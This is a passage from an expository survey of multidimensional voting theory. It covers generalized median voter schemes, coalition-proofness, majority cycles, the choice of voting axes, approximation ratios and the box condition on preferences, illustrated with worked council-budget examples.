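- Asha: clinic alone, nothing, both, bridge alone.
- Bruno: bridge alone, nothing, both, clinic alone.

If they vote truthfully, the town builds both projects. Both residents would rather have neither, because each would give up their favourite project to avoid the other's. If they agree to vote against both projects, neither is built.

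However, if Bruno keeps his word, Asha can vote for the clinic and get the clinic alone, her favourite outcome. Bruno has the same temptation, so neither can rely on the other unless they can make the agreement binding.

Peleg and Sudhölter formalize this observation using *coalition-proofness*, a game theory concept based on agreements that the parties would keep without enforcement. A single voter's report is stable if, given the others' reports, no other report gives that voter a better outcome. An agreement among several voters is self-enforcing if the part played by every smaller group is stable, given what the others do. The agreement is stable if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing agreement is better for everyone involved. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that truthful reporting is stable in this sense under every generalized median voter scheme, whatever the voters' multidimensional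 single-peaked preferences.

The proof is by induction on the number of voters. If we fix some voters' reports, the rule for the others is still a scheme, so by induction truth-telling is stable for every smaller group, and only an agreement among all the voters could upset it. Suppose there is a self-enforcing agreement that everyone prefers to the truthful outcome, and that it raises some coordinate. Then some voters have overstated their peaks in that coordinate, and a group of them could bring it back down, closer to their own peaks, by reporting their true peaks there. This contradicts the assumption that the agreement is self-enforcing. The same argument with the directions reversed rules out an agreement that lowers a coordinate.

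Peleg and Sudhölter take the smallest group that can gain by correcting some coordinate in this way. They show that all its members do better than under the agreement if they return to the truth in every coordinate. This group cannot be the whole electorate, because everyone prefers the agreement to universal truth-telling. Truth-telling is stable for the smaller group, so the group can credibly abandon the agreement, which is therefore not self-enforcing.

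A slightly stronger requirement fails. In another example from Peleg and Sudhölter, three voters decide by majority on three projects, say a clinic, a bridge and a school. The table gives the value of each project to each voter, and a voter's total is the sum of the values of the projects built.

| | Clinic | Bridge | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Voter 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

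If everyone is truthful, each project gets one vote, the town builds nothing, and everyone's total is 0. If all three vote for everything, the town builds all the projects and everyone's total is 1. No single voter can break this agreement, because each project has three votes and needs only two. But voters 1 and 2 can together drop the school, which raises each of their totals from 1 to 3 and cuts voter 3's to −3. Coalition-proofness also takes joint defections like this one into account, so the agreement does not count against truth-telling.

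These results all assume that preferences meet the box condition. Arribillaga and colleagues instead let voters hold any ranking, and study lies that a group can recognise as profitable without knowing how outsiders will vote, by comparing the outcomes that each joint report leaves possible. With three or more alternatives, dictatorships are the only onto, tops-only rules under which no group has such a lie. Other rules can still prevent such lies by small groups, and among rules that set a quota for each yes/no decision, simple majority on every decision gives the most protection.

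## Majority cycles and inefficient outcomes

On a line, the median peak beats every other level in a pairwise majority vote, majority preferences never cycle, and no other level is better for everybody. The coordinatewise median keeps only some of these properties. With two coordinates it can lose a majority vote, and with three it can pick a vector when another vector is better for every voter.

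### The only possible majority winner

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences meet the box condition, only the coordinatewise median m can be a Condorcet winner.

To see why, suppose x_k is below m_k for some coordinate k. More than half the voters have a peak whose coordinate k is m_k or higher. Let y be the vector x with coordinate k raised by one level. For each of these voters, y_k is between x_k and coordinate k of their peak, and y agrees with x everywhere else, so y is in the box between their peak and x. They all prefer y to x, so x loses to y. If x_k is above m_k, the same argument works with a step down.

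Repeating these steps leads from any vector to the median, with a majority in favour of each step. If the median is (20, 30), a council that starts at (50, 50) needs five votes to get there. In *On Division of the Question* (1972), Kadane proved that when voters have separable preferences, the median either beats everything else or belongs to a cycle whose members beat everything outside the cycle. The steps above show that the box condition is enough for this, without separability.

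The median also beats every vector that differs from it in a single coordinate, because the slice through both is a line, where Black's theorem applies. Any vector that beats the median therefore differs from it in at least two coordinates.

### A cycle over two budgets

In thousands of pounds, Asha's peak is (10, 40), Bruno's is (20, 10) and Carol's is (40, 30), so the median is (20, 30). Compared with the median, (30, 40) gives Asha her ideal roads budget but a worse library budget, and gives Carol a better library budget but a worse roads budget. The box condition lets each of them prefer either vector. If Asha cares more about roads and Carol more about the library, they outvote Bruno and (30, 40) beats the median.

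The result is a cycle:

- (20, 30) beats (30, 30), because Asha and Bruno want no more than 20 for the library.
- (30, 30) beats (30, 40), because Bruno and Carol want no more than 30 for roads.
- (30, 40) beats (20, 30), because of Asha and Carol.

None of the three councillors has (30, 40) as a peak. Nehring and Puppe note that with three voters, the median always beats each voter's peak, since it is in the box between any two of the peaks.

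Vidu (2002), in *Majority cycles in a multi-dimensional setting*, shows that the usual restrictions do little to prevent such cycles. If an odd number of voters have preferences that are separable and single-peaked on every slice, the majority relation also has these properties, so it has no cycle within a slice. Vidu also proves the converse: any relation with these properties that ranks every pair without ties is the majority relation of some group of such voters. The proof builds the group from pairs of voters who agree on one comparison and those that separability ties to it, and disagree on all the others, where their votes cancel.

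A majority cycle on a grid need not include every vector. For example, Asha, Bruno and Carol may all rank (50, 50) last, in which case it loses every vote.

### An outcome that everyone would change

With three coordinates, the voters can all prefer another outcome to the median. In the clinic, bridge and school example, 1 again stands for building a project and 0 for not building it. Voter 1's peak is (1, 0, 0), voter 2's is (0, 1, 0) and voter 3's is (0, 0, 1). Each project has one supporter and two opponents, so the median is (0, 0, 0).

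Voter 1 may have this ranking, from best to worst:

(1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1).

In Peleg and Sudhölter's example, the clinic is worth 4 to this voter, the bridge −1 and the school −2. The voter ranks combinations of projects by the sum of their values, so the ranking is additive and meets the box condition. All three voters in the example prefer building everything to building nothing.

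| Winner | Loser | Voters who prefer the winner |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 and 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 and 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | all three |

Building nothing also loses to each package of two projects and beats only the three single projects. A sequence of majority votes can lead from any of the eight packages to any other.

Kadane gives an example in the opposite direction, with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal taxes a different voter a dollar and gives the other two thirty cents each. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and together they leave every voter forty cents poorer. Kadane suggests that the committee might do best to adjourn.

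In each coordinate, the median lies between the rival vector's value and the peaks of a majority of voters. In the clinic example, these majorities are voters 2 and 3, voters 1 and 3, and voters 1 and 2, so nobody belongs to all three. With only two coordinates, the two majorities must share a voter, such as Bruno in the council. The median is in the box between that voter's peak and the rival, so the voter prefers the median. The coordinatewise median of an odd number of peaks is therefore always efficient with two coordinates. With more coordinates, any vector that everyone prefers to the median must differ from it in at least three.

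### Which strategy-proof rules are efficient

In *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, Nehring and Puppe determine exactly when a strategy-proof rule is also efficient. On a grid with two or more coordinates, such a rule can be efficient only if the same coalitions win on every question, regardless of the coordinate, the level, or whether the coalition wants more or less. This condition is also sufficient with two coordinates, but with three or more, only dictatorships are both strategy-proof and efficient.

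The easiest way to see why the coalitions must be the same is to look at a rule where they differ. Suppose the council uses phantoms at 30 and 40 for the library, to resist cuts, and the plain median for roads. Asha and Bruno now both have the peak (20, 20), and Carol's is (30, 30). Carol can raise the library budget to 30 on her own, but she needs a colleague to raise the roads budget, so the outcome is (30, 20). If Carol cares more about roads, and the other two mind extra library spending more than extra roads spending, all three prefer (20, 30).

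If the rule must also be anonymous, only the coordinatewise median with an odd number of voters qualifies. For three councillors with two budgets, only one of the 225 anonymous, onto and strategy-proof rules is efficient. With an even number of voters, no such rule is efficient, because a coalition of exactly half the voters would have to both win and lose against the other half. Giving the chair of a four-member council a second vote makes an efficient, strategy-proof rule possible for two budgets, but that rule is not anonymous.

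Border and Jordan claimed that strategy-proof, efficient rules must be dictatorial even with two coordinates. Nehring and Puppe point out that the published proof works only for two voters. With two voters, a rule that uses the same coalitions throughout must let one of them win every question.

The impossibility for three coordinates extends the clinic example to any number of voters. Suppose a rule has no dictator and uses the same winning coalitions for every coordinate. Take a winning coalition that would lose if any member left, and divide the electorate into one member of this coalition, the rest of the coalition, and everybody outside it. No group wins alone, but any two win together. If each group wants a different one of three projects, the rule rejects all three, although everyone may prefer all three to none.

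It is harder to establish how often this happens. Nehring and Puppe calculate that with three voters, three yes/no decisions and all admissible rankings equally likely, the median is inefficient with probability 1 in 18,432. The three peaks must each differ from the median in a different decision, which has probability 3 in 32. Each voter must then have one of the 4 rankings, out of the 48 for that peak, that place the vector opposite the median above the median itself. Real voters do not choose their rankings at random, so the figure mainly shows how special the pattern is.

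An outcome that is some voter's favourite is always efficient, but even in a large electorate the winning outcome may be nobody's favourite, because the number of vectors can far exceed the number of voters. In Los Angeles County in 1990, about 1.8 million people voted on 28 propositions, which allow some 268 million combinations, and nobody voted for the combination that won. This does not show that all the voters would have preferred some other combination, but we cannot rule that out by pointing to a voter whose favourite won.

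### Instability with continuous amounts

Much of the research on majority voting over several issues assumes that amounts vary continuously and that people prefer points at a smaller straight-line distance from their peak. Such preferences meet the box condition, because a point in the box between the peak and another point is at least as close to the peak as that other point in every coordinate.

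If three voters' peaks form a triangle, every point loses a majority vote to some other point. From any point that is not on the segment joining two voters' peaks, both voters gain by moving to the nearest point on that segment. No point is on all three sides, so some pair of voters always prefers to move.

Under the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem, as *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) presents it, a sequence of pairwise majority votes can lead from any policy to any other when there is no Condorcet winner, provided that someone adds suitable intermediate policies to the agenda. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved a version for preferences based on straight-line distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed only that utilities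 are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Under those assumptions, virtually all points generally belong to one cycle, and an agenda can end at a point that everyone likes less than some other point.

The 1979 result therefore covers preferences in which budgets are complements or substitutes. The box condition excludes these preferences, but the 1976 result shows that excluding them does not restore stability. The continuity of the space matters more than this exclusion. Vidu points out that on a finite grid a cycle may leave out some very bad alternatives, so majority voting can at least rule those out.

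Stable points sometimes exist. With four voters whose peaks are the corners of a quadrilateral, no majority prefers any other point to the one where the diagonals cross. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) studies such cases with an even number of voters and proves that a finite sequence of majority votes can reach the stable point from anywhere, even though it does not beat every other point directly. The required arrangement is easier to disrupt when there are more voters. With six, three segments between pairs of peaks must cross at a single point, and a small change in one peak is usually enough to prevent this.

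### Voting on one issue at a time

Defenders of coordinatewise voting reply that these cycles arise only if people can vote on packages. Kadane's remedy is division of the question, a parliamentary rule that lets a member ask for separate votes on the unrelated parts of a motion. If the chair always divides amendments this way, the coordinatewise median is the only platform that defeats every amendment.

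Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, connect the median to Kenneth Shepsle's 1979 theory of legislatures. Shepsle argued that dividing a complex decision among committees with separate jurisdictions creates stable outcomes that would not exist if members could propose any change. In the council, (20, 30) is stable in this sense because the majority chooses 20 for the library when roads get 30, and 30 for roads when the library gets 20. Under the box condition, the majority's choice for each budget doesn't depend on the other, so no other vector is stable in this sense.

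Asha and Carol could still get (30, 40) by agreeing that Asha will report 30 for the library and Carol 40 for roads. Like the agreement over the clinic and the bridge, this one would be hard to enforce, because Asha would gain by breaking it.

Separate votes also do not prevent inefficient outcomes. Kadane observes that under the usual rule a member has to request that an amendment be divided. If everyone prefers an amendment that changes three issues at once, nobody has a reason to ask for a division, and a chair who divides the amendment anyway prevents an improvement that all the members want.

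### How strongly voters must care

The defenders also reply that a package beats the median only if voters care much more about some issues than others. Anthony Downs called the voters behind such a package a "coalition of minorities". Each member can agree with the majority on some issues, as long as they care more about the issues on which they are outvoted.

Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, shows how to calculate when such a coalition can win on two yes/no issues. Suppose 60 per cent of voters take the majority position on each issue, and views on one are unrelated to views on the other. Then 36 per cent are in the majority on both issues, 16 per cent are in the minority on both, and 48 per cent are in the majority on only one. The package of minority positions wins only if more than about 71 per cent of this last group (34 of the 48 points) care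 more about the issue on which they are in the minority. If 75 per cent take the majority position on each issue, over 56 per cent are in the majority on both, and the package cannot win.

If no more than half of the mixed group care more about the issue they are losing, the package loses however views on the two issues are related, because its support is at most the average of the two minority shares, which is below half. Differences in intensity can therefore make the package win only if they are concentrated among people on the losing side of the issue they care more about.

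That pattern is plausible where each proposal benefits many people a little and harms a few a lot. Kadane suggests that it explains the votes on new state constitutions in the United States between 1967 and 1969. Five states put all the changes to voters as one package, and voters rejected all five. Four states divided theirs into a total of 37 parts, and voters approved 35. If most people favoured reform but many strongly objected to one provision or another, a single package would have united the objectors. Nine states are a small sample, though, and the ones that offered a single package may have proposed less popular changes.

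## Distance-based preferences and the choice of axes

The council has so far described each budget by its library and roads amounts. It could instead use their total and difference. Both descriptions identify the same budgets but give different boxes.

Suppose amounts can vary continuously. On the library and roads axes, the box between (30, 30) and (50, 30) contains only budgets that spend 30 on roads. These two budgets have totals of 60 and 80 and differences of 0 and 20, so on the total and difference axes, the box contains every budget with a total from 60 to 80 and a difference from 0 to 20, including (40, 40). Whether a preference meets the box condition can therefore depend on the axes.

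The councillor who wants to spend 60 thousand pounds in total violates the condition on the original axes. Let s be the amount by which a budget's total exceeds 60, and d its difference. This councillor's loss is then

|s| + 0.1 × max(|s|, |d|),

which never falls when s or d moves further from zero. On the new axes, the councillor meets a weak form of the box condition, which requires a vector in the box between the peak and z to be at least as good as z but allows ties. The weak form is enough to make coordinatewise medians strategy-proof, because it still guarantees that no outcome a voter can reach by lying is better than the truthful one.

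### Norms and the weak box condition

A norm assigns a length to every vector. Only the zero vector has length zero, doubling a vector doubles its length, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. City-block distance and straight-line distance both come from norms. Someone with a norm-based preference ranks outcomes by their distance from a peak, closest first, where distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors.

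A norm gives opposite gaps the same length, a symmetry that few participants in the Israeli polls consistently showed and that the box condition does not require. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions*, study where to build a bridge past a blocked stretch of road. The road runs from 0 to 1, the bridge from a to b, and a resident at x on the left must reach the far end. The resident's cost is

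|x − a| + k(b − a) + (1 − b),

where k is less than 1 because the bridge is quicker than the road. Moving a to the left of x costs 1 + k per unit, while moving it to the right costs only 1 − k. No norm gives these costs, but they are a sum of single-peaked terms, so the preference meets the box condition.

To say which norms meet the weak condition, we need the idea of an orthant, a region in which no coordinate changes sign. With two budgets, one orthant contains the gaps that overspend on both. A norm is *orthant-monotonic* if

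‖x‖ ≤ ‖y‖ whenever x_j y_j ≥ 0 and |x_j| ≤ |y_j| in every coordinate j.

The two inequalities mean that x is in the box between zero and y. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2020), in *Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting*, prove that a norm-based preference meets the weak box condition exactly when the norm is orthant-monotonic. A norm is orthant-monotonic exactly when setting one coordinate of a gap to zero never makes the gap longer.

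They also prove that the preference is separable exactly when the norm is monotonic, meaning that it depends only on the absolute values of the coordinates and never falls when they grow. One of their examples is a norm that is orthant-monotonic but not monotonic. Under this norm, a gap of ten extra buses and ten extra drivers has length 1, the same as ten extra buses alone, but ten extra buses with ten fewer drivers has length 2. Whether the resident prefers extra drivers to missing drivers therefore depends on the number of buses, but the resident's favourite number of drivers is among the best for any number of buses.

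Allowing ties also removes an earlier conflict. No preference can meet both the strict box condition and the compromise version of single-peakedness, but someone who judges a plan only by its largest departure from the peak meets both the weak box condition and the compromise version.

### Axes on which medians are strategy-proof

Gershkov and colleagues prove that, for voters with norm-based preferences, the coordinatewise median is strategy-proof exactly when the norm is orthant-monotonic on the axes used to compute the median. Voters can have different norms and keep them private, as long as every norm is orthant-monotonic on those axes. The result also covers medians with phantom voters.

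One direction follows from the earlier argument about option sets. For the other direction, suppose a norm fails the test. Then there is a gap x with a zero in coordinate k that becomes shorter when that coordinate changes to some value β. Let y be x with coordinate k changed to β, and let z be x with it changed to −β. Suppose one voter's peak is zero, half of the others have peak y, and the other half have peak z. The median is x, but if the first voter reports y, the median becomes y, which is closer to zero, so the voter gains by lying.

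For example, suppose an outcome that differs from a voter's peak by (x, y) is at distance |x + y|/4 + |x − y|/2 from it, so voters mind a change in the difference x − y twice as much as an equal change in the total x + y. Three voters have peaks (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2). The coordinatewise median is (2, 0), at distance 1.5 from the first voter's peak. If that voter reports (2, 2), the median becomes (2, 2), at distance 1. Lying doesn't help if we take the medians of the total and the difference instead, because the distance depends only on the size of each. With truthful reports, both medians are zero, and the outcome is the first voter's peak.

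Geometrically, a set of axes passes the test when moving along any axis never shortens a gap that has no component along it. With straight-line distance, this means that the gap and the axis are at right angles. For other norms, the gap is said to be Birkhoff–James orthogonal to the axis. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken showed in 1993 that two axes in the plane pass the test exactly when each is orthogonal to the other in this sense.

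Every norm on the plane has at least two such pairs of axes. One pair lies along the diagonals of the largest parallelogram that fits inside the set of vectors of length at most 1. The axes need not be at right angles. In the example above, the directions (1, 3) and (1, 1/3) also work. With three or more axes, checking pairs is not enough, because for each axis, every combination of the other axes must be orthogonal to it.

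For the family of l_p norms, Gershkov and colleagues find every suitable set of axes. These norms have the form

‖x‖ = (|x₁|^p + … + |x_K|^p)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

The norm gives city-block distance when p = 1 and straight-line distance when p = 2, and it approaches the size of the largest coordinate as p grows. For every p except 2, the suitable axes are the original ones and those obtained by pairing up some coordinates and replacing each pair with its sum and difference. With two budgets, the council can vote either on the library and road budgets or on their total and difference. With three budgets, there are four possible sets of axes, and with five there are 26. The list does not depend on p, so the rules stay strategy-proof even if each voter has a different, private value of p.

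This does not contradict the theorem that every onto, strategy-proof rule decides the given coordinates separately, because the theorem assumes that voters may have any preference that meets the box condition on those coordinates.

### Voters who need different axes

The resident with utility −(x² + y² − 1.6xy) over buses and drivers violates the box condition on the original axes because of the cross-term. On the diagonal axes a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2, the utility becomes

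−(0.2a² + 1.8b²),

which has no cross-term, so the strict box condition holds. Here a measures the size of the bus service and b the mismatch between buses and drivers. If every resident has this loss, with different peaks, the town can take the median of a and the median of b, and nobody gains by lying.

Suppose another resident's loss is x² + 4y². This resident sees no interaction between buses and drivers but minds errors in the number of drivers more than errors in the number of buses. On the diagonal axes, this loss is 2.5a² + 2.5b² − 3ab, which has a cross-term, so those axes suit the first resident but not the second. Some pair of slanted axes suits both, since two quadratic losses always share at least one pair, but a third resident can rule it out. If the third resident's loss is x² + y², the only axes it shares with x² + 4y² are the original ones, which do not suit the first resident.

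Gershkov and colleagues generalize this example. Suppose each voter's loss is a weighted sum of squares. If the weights vary enough between voters and there are at least as many voters as coordinates, only the original axes give a strategy-proof median. If the losses may also include cross-terms and there is at least one more voter than coordinates, no anonymous and unanimous rule is strategy-proof, in line with Border and Jordan's impossibility theorem. Changing axes therefore solves a council's problem only if its members agree on how the budgets interact.

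### Straight-line distance

If everyone ranks alternatives by straight-line distance from their peak, the box condition holds for any set of axes at right angles, because the squared distance is the sum of the squared gaps along the axes. Gershkov and colleagues show that it fails for axes at other angles.

The outcome still depends on the axes. Asha, Bruno and Carol have peaks (10, 40), (20, 10) and (40, 30), so the median on the original axes is (20, 30). Their totals are 50, 30 and 70, and their differences, first coordinate minus second, are −30, 10 and 10. The median total is 50 and the median difference is 10, which gives (30, 20). Both procedures are strategy-proof and spend 50 thousand pounds, but the two amounts are swapped.

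*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) collects the known results for two coordinates and an odd number n of voters. Every anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rule is a coordinatewise median with n − 1 phantoms on some pair of perpendicular axes. If the rule must also be efficient, it has no phantoms, and only the direction of the axes can vary.

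Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proves a similar result for any number of coordinates. Straight-line distance does not depend on direction, so preferences do not single out any axes, and Jia has to derive them from the rule itself. The theorem applies when there are three or more voters and covers anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rules that meet two further conditions.

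- If all the peaks shift by the same vector, the outcome shifts with them. This excludes rules tied to a landmark, such as a median with phantom voters at a fixed point.
- With the other reports fixed, a single voter can reach only a bounded set of outcomes. This excludes choosing the lowest peak on some axis, since one voter could then make the outcome as low as they liked.

Every such rule uses one set of perpendicular axes and, on each axis, selects the peak at a fixed rank, such as the second-lowest. The rank can be anything except the lowest or the highest, so with three voters it must be the median. Conversely, every rule of this form meets the conditions.

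Jia does not need to assume continuity, meaning that small changes in the reports have small effects on the outcome. A strategy-proof rule is continuous exactly when the set of outcomes it can produce is convex, and this holds for a unanimous rule because it can produce every point.

The proof relies on option sets. When all but two reports are fixed, exactly one point becomes the outcome whenever either remaining voter reports it, regardless of the other's report. As the fixed reports vary, these points define a rule for n − 2 voters. Jia shows that the option sets of this smaller rule are boxes, that all the boxes share the same axes, and that the smaller rule picks a fixed rank on each axis. The original rule uses the same axes and picks the next higher rank on each.

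### Total distance compared with the optimum

A town choosing a site for a clinic may want to minimise the total distance to the residents' favourite sites. The point that does so is the geometric median, but the rule that always chooses it is not strategy-proof. Researchers measure how much a strategy-proof rule loses by its *approximation ratio*, which is the largest possible value, over all lists of peaks, of the total distance under the rule divided by the smallest achievable total.

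For city-block distance, the coordinatewise median has a ratio of 1, because it minimises the total distance in each coordinate. With d coordinates, the city-block distance between two points is at least the straight-line distance and at most √d times as large, so the median's ratio for straight-line distance is at most √d.

In the plane, this bound of √2 is exact for an even number of voters. Suppose half the voters have the peak (1, 0) and half have the peak (0, 1), and the rule breaks ties downwards. The outcome is (0, 0), at a distance of 1 from every peak, while any point on the segment between the peaks has an average distance of √2/2 from the voters' peaks.

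For an odd number n, Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the ratio is

√2 × √(n² + 1) / (n + 1).

With three voters, the coordinatewise median's total Euclidean distance to the peaks is at most √5/2, or about 1.12, times the minimum possible total. Peaks at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) reach this bound. Their coordinatewise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, while the best point is (0, 1), with a total of 2√5, or about 4.47. When the number of voters is odd, no anonymous, strategy-proof rule in the plane has a lower worst-case ratio than the coordinatewise median.

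Many researchers expected the loss to keep growing with the number of coordinates, roughly as √d. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, prove that it does not. For any number of voters and coordinates, the median's ratio is at most

√(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55.

They give examples that approach this value as the number of coordinates grows, so the bound cannot be improved. For every l_p norm, the ratio also has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of coordinates and never exceeds 3.

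Jia shows that, with straight-line distance and at least three voters, the coordinatewise median has the lowest ratio of all anonymous, strategy-proof rules, for any number of coordinates.

1. It must be unanimous, because when all the peaks coincide the smallest total is zero and only their common location achieves it.
2. Shifting all the peaks far away in a suitable direction and shifting the outcome back gives, in the limit, a rule with no fixed landmarks and no higher ratio.
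3. The median's ratio is below 2, so the new rule's ratio is below n − 1. This implies that a single voter has only bounded influence.
4. The characterization theorem now applies, so the new rule picks a fixed rank on each axis.
5. Reflecting the axes turns each rank into its mirror image, for instance the second-lowest into the second-highest, without changing the ratio. For any list of peaks, the outcomes of the reflected rules are the corners of a box that contains the median. Total distance is a convex function of the site, so at least one corner is no better than the median. The new rule therefore cannot have a lower ratio than the median.

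Anonymity matters when there are few voters. Jia considers four voters with peaks (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The values in each coordinate are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so a median rule that breaks ties downwards chooses (0, 0, 0). The total distance from the peaks to this point is about 7.73, compared with 5.20 for (1, 1, 1), a ratio of about 1.49. With three or more coordinates, every median rule for four voters that uses fixed tie-breaking has a worst-case ratio at least this high.

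Counting one voter's report twice gives five reports and removes the ties. The resulting rule is still strategy-proof, and its ratio is only √2, or about 1.41, even though the total distance still counts each voter once. The advantage of treating voters unequally disappears as the number of voters grows. For any fixed number of coordinates, the lowest ratio that any strategy-proof rule can achieve, anonymous or not, approaches the median's highest ratio over all numbers of voters. So no family of strategy-proof rules can guarantee a ratio below √(6√3 − 8) for all numbers of voters and coordinates.

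### Choosing which issues to vote on

Approximation ratios measure how a rule performs under the worst arrangement of peaks. Gershkov and colleagues (2019) instead ask which axes work best on average when voters' peaks come from a known type of distribution. They assume that each voter's loss is the squared straight-line distance from their peak, so the mean of the peaks minimises the total loss. But voters would have a reason to exaggerate their peaks if the planner chose the mean, so the planner takes the median along each axis and chooses only the axes.

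The coordinatewise median depends on which axes the planner uses, but the mean does not. With many voters, the average loss is the variance of the peaks plus the squared distance between the median and the mean. Only the second term depends on the axes, so the best axes are those that bring the median closest to the mean.

The United States Congress changed its procedure in a similar way in 1974. It had voted on spending requests one at a time, so the total was the sum of whatever the separate votes approved. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act required a vote on the total first.

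The second vote can be on the library budget instead of the difference. Suppose the council has fixed the total at 50. Asha's best split is (10, 40), and Bruno and Carol both prefer (30, 20) to any other split of 50. The median library budget is 30, so the outcome is (30, 20), as it was when they voted on the difference. But the order of the votes matters. If the council votes on the library first and the total second, it chooses 20 for the library and then a total of 50, which gives (20, 30).

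Voting first on the total and then on the difference between programmes can bring the outcome closer to the mean. Gershkov and colleagues consider two programmes for which the voters' ideal amounts are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so many voters want little and a few want a lot. The median for each programme is about 0.69, so separate votes give a total of about 1.39. Voting on the total gives about 1.68, the median of the voters' ideal totals. The median difference is zero, so each programme gets about 0.84, which is closer to the mean of 1. The part of the loss that depends on the axes falls from about 0.19 to 0.05.

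The total also rises in this example, although many supporters of the 1974 reform expected it to reduce deficits. More generally, suppose ideal amounts for the two programmes are independent and identically distributed. If larger amounts are always less common than smaller ones, voting on the total first gives lower losses and a larger total. If larger amounts are always more common, losses are still lower, but the total is smaller.

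Separate votes on each programme are sometimes better than a vote on the total. In another example from the article, each voter's ideal amount for each programme is 0, 0.45 or 1, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The median for each programme, 0.45, is close to the mean of 0.435, but the median total is 1, while the mean total is 0.87.

The original issues are rarely the best axes if voters' peaks on them are independent. In that case, Gershkov and colleagues show that a small rotation of the axes reduces the average loss if the median on each issue lies between the mean and the most common value, and the median and mean differ on at least one issue. A small rotation could correspond to giving two agencies slightly overlapping responsibilities and voting on each agency's budget.

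The possible gain is limited because the median of any distribution is at most one standard deviation from the mean. The extra loss from using medians therefore never exceeds the loss at the mean, so the mean's loss is at least 50 per cent of the median's on any right-angled axes. If the two issues have independent, identically distributed peaks, voting on the total and the difference raises this guarantee to two thirds, because the median difference equals the mean difference and only the total contributes extra loss. For log-concave distributions, which include the normal and exponential distributions, the guarantee is about 88 per cent.

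## Is the box condition necessary for good voting rules?

If everyone's preferences meet the box condition, nobody gains by lying to a council that decides each budget with a generalized median voter scheme. Some of these schemes are also strategy-proof for preferences that violate the condition. How much of the condition a council needs depends on the rule it uses and on what other properties it wants that rule to have.

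### Why the median needs the whole condition

Suppose three councillors use the coordinatewise median, and one of them violates the box condition. This councillor has peak p and ranks z above y, although y is in the box between p and z. Let the other two have peaks y and z. In every coordinate, y_k is between p_k and z_k, so the outcome is y. If the first councillor reports z instead, two of the three reported peaks are z, so the outcome is z, which this councillor prefers.

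For example, the councillor who wants to spend 60 thousand pounds in total has the peak (30, 30) but ranks (10, 50) above (30, 50). If the other peaks are (30, 50) and (10, 50), the outcome is (30, 50) when the councillor votes truthfully and (10, 50) when the councillor reports (10, 50) as their peak.

The argument works for any odd number of voters above one, with half of the other voters at y and half at z. The median is therefore strategy-proof only if every preference meets the box condition. This assumes only that the domain is *minimally rich*, meaning that every vector is the peak of at least one permitted preference.

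### Rules that need only part of it

Suppose the council instead adopts the lowest peak for each budget. If a councillor with the peak (30, 30) reports truthfully, neither budget can exceed 30. The councillor therefore does no harm by ranking (50, 30) above (40, 30), which the box condition forbids.

In 1999, Barberà and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences keep a given scheme strategy-proof on a minimally rich domain. Their answer is easiest to state in terms of the scheme's yes/no questions, such as "at most 20 thousand pounds?". Suppose y differs from z and is in the box between a voter's peak and z. The voter must rank y above z if two further conditions hold:

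- y is a possible outcome when the voter reports truthfully;
- on every question that y and z answer differently, the voter's report can sometimes change the answer.

No other comparison is restricted, apart from those that follow by transitivity.

These conditions describe the only changes a lie can bring about. Under any scheme, the truthful outcome is in the box between the voter's peak and any other outcome the voter could get. To get that other outcome, the voter must also be able to change the answer to every question on which the two differ. For the converse, Barberà and colleagues go from y to z in small steps. For each step, they place every other voter's peak at one end or the other, so that the voter's own report decides between the two ends.

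For a councillor with the peak (30, 30) on the council's grid, the number of comparisons that the theorem settles varies widely between rules.

| Rule | Pairs settled, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Coordinatewise median of three councillors | 96 |
| Lowest peak in each budget | 55 |
| This councillor decides the library budget and a colleague decides the roads budget | 40 |
| This councillor decides both budgets | 24 |

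The full box condition consists of all 96 pairs, and the 24 pairs only establish that (30, 30) is the peak. The full condition is necessary whenever everyone's report can matter on every question and no one person can keep a budget above or below any level.

A rule that gives each coordinate to one voter, who may control several, is a *generalized dictatorship*. If Asha decides the library budget and Bruno the roads budget, Asha has no influence over roads. She needs only to prefer her favourite library budget to every other, whatever Bruno chooses. Her ranking of the other library budgets may have valleys and may change with the roads budget. For the council to be able to give either budget to any member, each member's best value in each coordinate must be the same on every slice. This condition is called top-separability.

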